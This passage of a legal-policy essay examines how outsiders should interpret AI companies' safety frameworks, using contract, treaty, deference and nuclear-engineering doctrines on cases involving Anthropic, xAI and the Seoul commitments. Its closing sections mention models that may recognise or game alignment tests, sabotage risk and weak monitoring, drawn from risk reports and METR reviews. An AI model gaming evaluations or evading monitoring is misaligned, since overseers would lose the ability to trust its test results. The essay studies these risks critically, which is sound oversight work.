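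Both companies place fewer checks on interpreting their policies than on amending them. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the text of its policy, and the company must publish the change. The officer can act alone in interpreting the text and need not publish anything. Yet a bold enough interpretation has the same effect as an amendment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant help but found that they did not meet the new threshold. It made the change openly, in a numbered version of the policy. If the officer had instead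 interpreted "significantly help" to mean "replace a scarce expert", the effect would have been the same, but the public might never have known.

### Satisfaction clauses and good faith

Courts have long dealt with promises that depend on the promisor's own opinion. For example, a buyer may agree to pay for a machine only if it is "satisfactory", and then refuse to pay, saying it is not. Under section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the preferred test is objective where practicable, so the buyer must pay if a reasonable person in the same position would be satisfied. If the contract clearly makes the buyer's own opinion decisive, the buyer may refuse to pay because of honest dissatisfaction, even if it is unreasonable, but may not pretend to be dissatisfied.

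*Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983) shows how strongly American judges prefer the objective test. A builder put up aluminium walls for a General Motors factory under a contract that made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final. The owner's representative rejected the walls because the finish did not look uniform when viewed from an angle in bright sunlight. Judge Richard Posner upheld a verdict for the builder. He doubted that the parties had meant to let the owner's taste decide whether an ordinary factory wall was acceptable, whatever their standard form said.

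The Supreme Court of California applied the honesty test in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). A developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out, arguing that the developer had promised nothing because he could always say he was dissatisfied. The court disagreed, holding that a lease involves too many considerations for a reasonable-person test, but that the developer's duty to judge the leases in good faith was enough to make his promise real.

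A safety framework contains decisions of both sorts. How often a filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents can be measured, much like a machine's performance, so an objective test would suit a promise about the filter. Judging whether a model's overall risk is acceptable is more like judging the quality of a set of leases. The objective test becomes more practical as a company publishes more data, which gives a company that wants to keep its discretion a reason to publish less.

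These cases reflect a more general duty of good faith and fair dealing, which every contract carries under section 205 of the Restatement. Courts often use it to review how one party exercises discretion over something the other cares about. California courts sometimes enforce an express grant of discretion without such review. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had the right to market Tom Waits's early recordings or, "at our election", to refrain. An appeals court declined to consider whether the company had refrained in good faith. The company had guaranteed a minimum payment in any event, so the contract still bound it to something even if it marketed nothing.

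The *Waits* case gives a company some support. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, whatever it concludes about the risk, so its policy would not be empty even if the company could decide entirely for itself what counts as adequate. But the argument is weaker when a statute requires the framework. California's legislature ordered developers to comply with their frameworks, and it would be strange to read that order as satisfied whenever a developer says it has complied.

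### Self-judging clauses between states

Governments give themselves even broader discretion. Many treaties let a state withhold cooperation if it "considers" that its security is at stake, and governments have argued that no court may review that decision.

The International Court of Justice rejected the strongest form of that argument in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Djibouti had asked for France's file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty between the two countries allowed France to refuse if it considered that handing over the file was likely to prejudice its essential interests. The court accepted that this gave France very considerable discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. The French investigating judge's reason was that the file contained defence secrets, and the court found that this reason fell within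 the clause.

France lost on another point, because the treaty separately required reasons for any refusal and France had given Djibouti none at the time. Djibouti learned the reasons only during the litigation, which the court held was too late. So a state could have a good reason for its decision and still break its obligations by not giving that reason.

A panel of the World Trade Organization went further in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia relied on a clause allowing any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations, and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The panel held that it could decide whether there was an emergency, because the words "which it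 considers" did not apply to that condition. It let Russia define its own security interests, as long as Russia did so in good faith and did not simply relabel a trade interest. It also required Russia's measures to be at least a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia met these requirements and won.

Both cases show that a reader of a self-judging clause should first identify which decision the promisor has reserved. When Anthropic writes that it remains free to pause in circumstances "in which we deem them appropriate", it reserves the choice to pause, and an outsider could hardly object. But the phrase doesn't let Anthropic decide whether it published a report on time. Even a reserved decision must be honest and minimally plausible. Plausibility is an easy test to pass, though, and a company that wants the public to trust its safety decisions should probably meet a higher standard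 than the one applied to a state defending its border.

### When an author's reading of its own rule earns deference

American agencies often interpret regulations they wrote themselves, and for decades federal courts deferred to nearly any reading that was not plainly wrong. Critics said this deference rewarded vague drafting, a worry that also leads courts to read ambiguous contracts against their drafters. Justice Elena Kagan replied in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that there was almost no evidence of agencies writing vague rules on purpose. Her opinion for the Supreme Court kept the deference but set strict conditions on it.

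James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had won disability benefits for post-traumatic stress and wanted them backdated to his first claim in the 1980s. The backdating depended on whether newly found service records were "relevant" under a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. The department read the word narrowly, and a lower court deferred to that reading. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had deferred too quickly.

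The Supreme Court held that a court must first use all its ordinary tools of interpretation, and may defer only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous. Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable, be its official position rather than a staff member's opinion, and draw on its expertise. Kagan noted that an agency understands the chemistry of a drug better than a judge does, but not a simple term of property law. The reading must also reflect "fair and considered judgment", so a court should not defer to a convenient position adopted for litigation, a rationalisation of something the agency has already done, or a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one. Kisor still lost in the end, because the lower court decided, without deferring to the department, that the department's reading was correct.

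*Kisor* does not entitle companies to deference. The doctrine presumes that Congress wanted the agency to resolve such questions, and no legislature has given Anthropic or OpenAI that role. Unlike these companies, an agency also answers to an elected president. But *Kisor*'s conditions are useful because they show what an author would have to do to deserve deference. They also show why outsiders should look at when and how a company states its reading. Outsiders will have to do this with the note in which OpenAI clarified its framework during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

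### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Together, these doctrines suggest that outsiders should defer to a company's judgement if the company honestly held it, recorded its reasons at the time, reached a conclusion that a reasonable expert could reach, and reads its words the same way even when the answer is inconvenient. Anthropic's decisions about its threshold for automated research are a good test case.

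Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

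In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

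Anthropic's decision that it had not met the threshold seems honest, because it followed the company's best estimate. The public wording was less candid, since it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. The decision was also reasonable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

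Anthropic had a record of its reasons in August, but outsiders could see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A secret record still has some value because it stops a company from inventing its reasons later, but only someone with access can hold the company to it.

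On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. An admission is easier to believe than a denial, though a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The company has promised further reports, and until they appear outsiders cannot judge whether the determination was reasonable.

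Consistency is harder to assess. Anthropic revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covered. The revision made clear that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, if other factors slowed and overall progress stayed constant. The timing may look suspicious, but Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the report.

The word "expect" raises a more serious doubt. The policy included it in August, yet the dispute over the August report concerned acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data. The company's two decisions are consistent if its forecasts rose during the autumn, but if it already expected a doubling in August, it should have declared the threshold met then. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence that the redactions kept it from sharing. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt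 by publishing when it made those forecasts and whether they pointed to a doubling, even if it kept the detailed figures secret.

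## The third view: read the promise by its purpose, as treaties are read

The contract-law and deference views both start from a document that one company wrote for itself. But in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents agreed to a single text, the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The third view holds that an outsider should read such a text as international lawyers read a treaty, using its purpose to choose among the possible meanings of its words.

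The Seoul commitments resemble promises between states more than a sales contract. The companies got no payment or service in return. A press release from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), described the promises as made to the two governments "as well as the public at large". No court has obvious authority over all sixteen companies. It is also hard to say who drafted the commitments, since a South Korean minister, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024), said the companies had established them "in collaboration with" the governments. States often make promises to each other publicly and without payment, and frequently no court can hear the dispute. Treaty law therefore had to develop rules that one foreign ministry could apply to another government's promise and expect that government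 to accept.

But treaty law can't make the Seoul commitments binding. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) applies to treaties between states. Its article on other agreements mentions those with "other subjects of international law", but companies do not normally belong to that category. The signatories also called their commitments "voluntary". An outsider who borrows the convention's method of interpretation should therefore do so only where the reasons for that method also apply to the commitments.

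### Articles 31 and 32, step by step

Under the general rule in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a reader must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader considers these together, rather than settling the ordinary meaning first and consulting the purpose only if that meaning is unclear.

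Good faith rules out readings that fit the wording but that nobody could honestly defend to the other parties. For example, a company could not claim to have published a framework by posting it for an hour on a page no one could find.

Ordinary meaning gives way to a special meaning if the parties intended one. The signatories at Seoul defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and they limited the commitments to such models (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA, 2024). A signatory whose models lag well behind the leaders might therefore owe very little.

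A treaty's context includes its whole text, with any preamble and annexes, and related documents that all the parties accepted when they concluded it. In the Seoul commitments, the promise to publish a "safety framework" appears in the opening paragraph, and eight numbered paragraphs further down describe what the companies will do. Readers need those later paragraphs to know what a framework has to contain.

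Readers usually find a text's object and purpose in its title, preamble and structure. The Seoul signatories committed to act "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI" and grouped their promises under three outcomes: managing risks, being accountable, and being transparent to outsiders. They also promised to develop frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", so safety is not the only aim, and a reader can't always choose the strictest meaning just because it seems safest.

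Under Article 31, any later agreement between the parties on interpretation also counts, as do relevant rules of international law. Later practice counts only if it "establishes the agreement of the parties", which is a demanding test. If several companies ignore a requirement, their conduct does not show that the others agreed to drop it.

Under article 32, a reader may use the negotiating history and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty either to confirm a meaning already reached, or to find one if article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result. This is stricter than the Californian rule in *Pacific Gas*, under which a judge must at least look at outside evidence before calling a contract clear. One reason for the difference is that states often join a treaty whose negotiations they never attended. Similarly, four more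 companies had joined the Seoul commitments by March 2025, according to METR.

### Giving words an effect, and letting their meaning change

International courts prefer a reading that gives a term some effect over one that gives it none. The Vienna Convention does not state this principle of effectiveness separately. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, thought the Convention's references to good faith and purpose already covered it.

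The International Court of Justice relied on the principle in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009). An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would have limited Costa Rica to carrying goods. The court preferred "for the purposes of commerce", mainly because Nicaragua's translation made the rest of the sentence meaningless.

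Nicaragua also argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, so the treaty didn't cover boats carrying tourists. The court disagreed, holding that parties who use a generic term in a treaty meant to last must usually have expected its meaning to develop, and that by 2009 commerce included carrying passengers for money.

The Seoul signatories used a term of this kind when they promised to implement "current best practices" on safety. They set no end date, and they knew the science was changing. Under the reasoning in *Costa Rica*, a company that in 2026 still tested its models exactly as good companies did in May 2024 would have trouble showing that its practice was current. The argument doesn't extend to specific terms, so it couldn't justify reading a threshold of 50 deaths as 500.

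The court set a limit on effectiveness too, in a 1950 advisory opinion. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were refusing to appoint their members to commissions meant to settle disputes under their peace treaties. The treaties allowed the UN Secretary-General to appoint a third member, and the court had to decide whether he could do so when only one side had named anyone. It said he could not, although this left the commissions unable to work, because its duty was to interpret the treaties, not revise them. Likewise, a reader may prefer the meaning under which a safety promise has some effect, but may not add a threshold that the company left out.

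### Promises that one side makes alone

A company's own framework resembles a unilateral declaration more than a treaty. States sometimes bind themselves by such declarations. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. French officials then began to say that the tests would end, and the International Court of Justice (1974) reviewed their statements in order. In June 1974 the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the coming tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last of their type. In July the president told a press conference that this round would be the last. In October the defence minister twice ruled out atmospheric tests for 1975, and when somebody remarked that he had not added "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

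In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself. The court explained that a public undertaking made with the intention to be bound is binding even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return. Other states may place confidence in it and insist that the promisor respect it. By nine votes to six, the court found that Australia's claim no longer had any object, because France had already promised what Australia wanted.

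This is the most helpful precedent for anyone who thinks a public safety promise should count without a bargain, but the court also said that when a state limits its own freedom of action, "a restrictive interpretation is called for". Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), too, a declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific, and an interpreter must resolve doubts about its scope restrictively. In its commentary, the commission calls for great caution, particularly where a declaration has no specific addressee. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, for example, the court declined to hold Mali to its president's remark to an interviewer that he would accept a commission's ruling even if it ran the border through his capital.

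Reading against the drafter gives the opposite result to a restrictive reading. For Anthropic's old threshold for compressed AI progress, it favours doubled research productivity, whereas a restrictive reading favours doubled progress. The two approaches also treat a wide audience in opposite ways. When a company addresses the whole public, contract lawyers think readers deserve protection because they had no chance to negotiate, whereas the commission thinks the company may not have meant to promise anyone anything.

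The restrictive rule should carry less weight for companies. It protects the freedom of sovereign states, because international law does not lightly presume that they have given it up. A company is not sovereign, and it publishes a framework partly to win trust. Its better argument for a cautious reading is fair notice, which applies mainly when the state wants to impose a penalty.

The restrictive rule also covers only doubts that remain after a reader has considered the text, context and circumstances. In the *Nuclear Tests* case, it did not preserve France's qualification about the normal course of events, because later statements had left that qualification out. The rule also carries little weight for a text that several parties agreed together. In *Costa Rica*, the court refused to start from a restrictive reading of the treaty, even though it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty over its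 own river. So a company can fairly invoke the rule for its own framework, but not for the Seoul commitments.

### Testing conduct against its stated aim

A reader who knows a promise's purpose must still judge whether the promisor's conduct serves it. With AI, this can seem like a scientific question that courts should not decide. The International Court of Justice dealt with the same difficulty in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

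The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", on conditions it "thinks fit". Japan had permits to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia said this was really commercial whaling. Each side appealed to the convention's purpose, but the preamble mentions both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry, and the court decided that neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading was justified.

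As with the self-judging clauses, the court first asked what the government could decide for itself. Japan could set the conditions of its permits, but whether the killing was for research did not depend on Japan's opinion alone. The court then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It said its role was not to settle questions of science or whaling policy.

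The court could answer this question largely from Japan's own records. Japan had hardly studied whether non-lethal methods would be enough, and had not properly explained how it chose its sample sizes. It killed no humpbacks, and only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, yet it kept its targets and maintained that the research was on track. After several years, it had published very little research. The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

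The test is stricter than the minimal plausibility that the WTO panel asked of Russia, but it still leaves scientific judgments to scientists. An outsider applying it to a safety framework would ask why the company chose this measure and this number, whether it considered alternatives, and whether it changed its approach when results didn't fit. A company that has thought about its thresholds can answer without revealing much secret information.

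### xAI's draft and the Paris deadline

At Seoul, the companies agreed to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, in line with the commitments they made there. They also agreed "to demonstrate how they have achieved this" by each publishing a framework on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed. On the day the summit opened, xAI (2025) released an eight-page document marked "draft". It called this a first iteration that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development", and planned to release an updated version within three months. The draft lists tests of dangerous knowledge, but in place of most thresholds it has "X%" followed by an example. On a test of practical virology the example was 15 per cent, when expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent and the best models 35.4 per cent. An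 actual limit of 15 per cent would have required safeguards that kept a model's score well below what existing models could reach. But xAI said it would choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds in a future version.

xAI's draft did not "demonstrate how they have achieved this", because it excluded every model the company was building or selling at the time and so showed nothing about how xAI developed or deployed them. It did not apply to Grok 3, which xAI launched a week later. The draft did concern severe risks, and the label "draft" shouldn't decide the matter, since a company could follow a draft as faithfully as a final policy. The signatories had also said that their approaches might evolve with the science, but that clause doesn't help xAI much, because it assumes that a company already has an approach in place.

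The missing thresholds are a separate problem, because the companies promised in the second numbered paragraph to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. These were due in Paris with the rest of the framework. xAI could point out that the deadline is attached to publishing a framework and that the second paragraph has none, but the eighth paragraph refers to "their safety framework (as described under I-VI)", which includes the thresholds. If blanks were enough, a company could have met the deadline with a framework left entirely blank. The signatories also wrote at the end that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which nobody can do when the threshold is X per cent.

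xAI had made the gap worse by writing that safeguards "are adequate only if" Grok's results fall "within stated thresholds". That is an unusually firm definition of "adequate", but until xAI stated the thresholds no one could apply it. The next sentences also allow for a release whose benefits outweigh its risks on a particular benchmark.

Statements from the time of the summit confirm this reading. When the text is already clear, article 32 allows such statements to be used only to confirm its meaning. The day after the signing, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that, before the French summit, developers would publish frameworks on how they would measure risks. The law firm Freshfields told its clients that details of the thresholds were also due before then.

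Later practice doesn't help xAI's case. In March 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. Two of the three without them came from Cohere and Naver, which had signed at Seoul, but two omissions don't establish that all the signatories had agreed to make thresholds optional. METR included xAI among the nine, but its survey recorded which elements a policy contained, and a placeholder is enough to show that a company intends to use thresholds. METR found no conditions for halting deployment in xAI's draft, though the signatories had promised to set those out too.

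So xAI missed the Paris deadline, though it did more than a company that published nothing. The Midas Project concluded that most of the companies had failed to meet every component of the promise.

xAI's revised draft of 20 February (xAI, 2025) kept the placeholders and the plan to update within three months. The Midas Project counted from the first draft and found that xAI had missed a 10 May deadline, as *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported. Counting from the second draft would have given the company only ten more days. In July, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described another launch with little for outsiders to check.

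On 20 August xAI (2025) published a version that was no longer a draft and applied to its current models. Under it, a model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. By then xAI had largely done what it had promised to do by February.

xAI had not explained either number, although at Seoul it had promised to say how it decided on its thresholds. The *Whaling* test is useful here. xAI developed the questions for the first condition with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and a cap on dangerous answers plainly serves the aim of preventing misuse. The second condition is harder to defend. xAI offered it as the threshold for loss of control, saying that deception may raise that risk. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*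 objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Without settling that dispute, a court could ask why a model that lies 49 per cent of the time should pass, or why xAI had used the same figure as an example in February. It could also ask why xAI had dropped the draft's proposed measures of whether a model values power or resists correction, which seem closer to the stated aim. xAI did say that it planned to add thresholds and that realistic tests were hard to build.

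xAI (2025) kept both numbers in the framework it issued on 30 December to comply with California's SB 53, but the version of 30 June 2026 has neither. In the later version, xAI (2026) promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are "acceptable", after reviewing undefined "risk tiers" and weighing the evidence as a whole. Other companies have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

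Dropping the numbers does not by itself break the Seoul promise, because the signatories agreed that thresholds could rest on capabilities, safeguards or other factors. But undefined tiers are no easier to check than X per cent. xAI took much of its new vocabulary from the European Code of Practice, which, as METR quotes it, requires risk tiers to be "measurable". That technical document is a better guide to what xAI now means by "acceptable" than the purpose of the Seoul commitments is.

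## The fourth view: "adequate" takes its meaning from technical standards

On the fourth view, outsiders should interpret the vague words in a safety framework as engineers would, using technical standards and the methods of people who manage other dangerous technologies. An engineer who calls a bridge's foundations adequate is reporting the result of a check. Colleagues can ask what load the foundations have to carry and which design code the engineer used, and then repeat the calculation.

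Contract law supports this view, since it gives technical words the meaning that specialists give them, and specialists write the frameworks. A published standard also exists before the dispute starts, so a company has fair notice of what "adequate" requires, and a critic can't invent a stricter test afterwards. The biggest attraction is that an engineering committee can sometimes set a figure for acceptable risk, which can't be derived from a reasonable reader's understanding or from the purpose of the Seoul commitments.

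### The blanks in "adequate"

A lock that is adequate for a garden shed is not adequate for a bank vault. Before anyone can apply the word to an AI company's safeguards, they need to know which harm the safeguards should prevent, how much risk of that harm may remain, and how sure the company must be that the risk is no higher. If H is the harm, r the highest tolerable risk and c the required confidence, safeguards are adequate when

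P(risk of H ≤ r, given the evidence) ≥ c.

Companies have mostly said what H is. OpenAI, for example, lists its categories of severe risk and specifies how large a harm has to be to count. But it gives no value for r, and companies and their critics usually don't mention c. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate if one has assumed a confidence of 60 per cent and the other 99 per cent without saying so.

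A reader also has to know whether r covers the whole risk or only the risk the company adds. Anthropic's policy allows for the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. If r covers only the added risk, safeguards could become "adequate" because a competitor had behaved badly.

### "Adequate protection" in nuclear law

For seventy years, the U.S. Atomic Energy Act has required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define how much protection is adequate, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has to decide. The leading case on how it may do so is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

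The dispute was about older reactors. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would order a safety upgrade to a licensed plant only if the upgrade substantially increased protection and the increase justified the cost. The rule made an exception for upgrades needed to prevent "undue risk", the NRC's other term for a lack of adequate protection. But the NRC told the court that the exception covered only its existing definition of undue risk, and that it would consider costs before adopting a stricter one.

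The D.C. Circuit held that they could not. It found two tiers in the statute. The NRC must set the level of adequate protection without regard to cost, and must then enforce it "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". It may also demand safety beyond that level, where it may weigh costs freely. The court added that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. It struck down the whole rule as "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had drafted it that way on purpose. Justice Kagan later found almost no evidence of such deliberate vagueness in *Kisor*.

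The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988. According to its guidance, the NRC now ignores economic cost in "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection" and in making a plant's operator keep the operator's own written commitments, so a nuclear company cannot escape such a commitment by showing that it has become expensive. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) upheld the new rule. The NRC had still not defined adequate protection in general terms, and the court let it decide case by case, using its technical expertise. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant has adequate protection if it meets the agency's detailed regulations, so the term's meaning depends heavily on engineering standards.

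An AI company that promises "adequate" safeguards has not necessarily promised to ignore cost. The court relied on the history of the Atomic Energy Act and on its silence about costs, and conceded that the word "adequate" implies some discretion. One of the three judges thought the majority did not need to decide the point. But part of the reasoning applies to any safety finding. The court adopted a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor observed that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". An AI model's usefulness, or the prospect that a rival will release something worse, may be a good reason to accept more danger, but neither makes the safeguards any better. A company that relies on such a reason should say that it is accepting the danger, not that its safeguards are adequate.

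### When nobody has filled in the blanks

A court may set aside a vague safety duty that has no body of technical rules behind it, as happened in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients after an employee installed file-sharing software on a work computer. The FTC ordered the laboratory to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside because it required LabMD to overhaul its security with little explanation of how.

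The court imagined how a judge would enforce the order. The FTC's expert would testify that the programme lacked a certain measure, LabMD's expert would reply that a reasonable programme did not need it, and the judge would find nothing in the order to help decide between them. The FTC has since written more specific orders, which require measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption.

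The same contest between experts could follow if California sued OpenAI for failing to implement "appropriate safety mitigations". OpenAI might get less sympathy than LabMD did, because it chose the words itself and because *LabMD* concerned a court's power to punish disobedience of an order, where judges insist on precision. The judge would still need a standard to measure the mitigations against, and published guidance can help provide one. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel group for poor data security under a statute that bans "unfair" practices in very general terms. The court rejected the group's argument that it had no fair notice, partly because the FTC had published a guide advising businesses against several of the things the group had done.

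### What AI companies can borrow now

European officials have the most demanding phrase to work with. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. The Code defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A signatory therefore can't defend its framework merely by showing that it matches its competitors' frameworks.

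German law has long used phrases of this kind. In a 1978 case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court explained how they differ. If a statute refers to the "generally recognised rules of technology", a judge need only find out what most practitioners accept, but the law always lags behind new developments. "State of the art" ties the test to the latest technical developments, and the judge has to enter into the engineers' disagreements. The German nuclear statute went further and required the "state of science and technology". Under that standard, if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the plant gets no licence. The court approved the open wording because a fixed rule would have kept safety at the level of the year parliament wrote it.

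On this scale, the EU Code resembles the middle standard. California's SB 53 requires less because it refers to what the industry already agrees on, and a developer need only describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices" and national and international standards.

The standards are uneven. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, which shows that the company has a process for managing risk but not that any model's risk is low. The AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology is also mostly about process. Security standards are further along, because AI companies can use what other industries have learned about protecting secrets. In its example framework, METR borrows a security level from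 the research institute RAND for protecting a model against theft. The example also includes a measurable threshold for cyberattacks, which a model crosses if it can succeed half the time at offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. But METR warns that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient, and says it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

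No standard gives an agreed value of r for AI, but other industries have one. Aircraft designers must keep the chance of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's safety regulator treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures can't be applied directly to AI. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be broadly acceptable by the British measure, but the expected toll would be some 8,000 deaths a year and the bad outcome would be extinction. The British figures are for individuals, and regulators usually want much lower probabilities for accidents that kill many people at once. Someone has to decide how much lower, because interpreting the word "acceptable" can't settle it.

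For loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody even has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine its developers. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced internationally, but lacks the common understanding of current risks needed to discuss such standards.

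### Safety cases: adequate protection and adequate proof

Companies that can't borrow a number can still borrow the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The author states a top-level claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can find any weak step. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

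Industries use such arguments partly because experience can't establish that a disaster is very rare. If a system runs for n years without an accident, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 years without an accident, and AI companies have only weeks of use to draw on. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on weeks of use without a major incident, which are decent evidence about everyday behaviour but very little evidence about catastrophes.

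Anthropic has come closest to publishing safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment, present across most situations, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its alignment tests, and says that each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists, that models may recognise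 tests more often than it believes, could be such a reason.

In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

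These findings are consistent because one concerns whether the public has adequate protection and the other concerns whether anyone has adequate proof of it. METR (2026) had made the same distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

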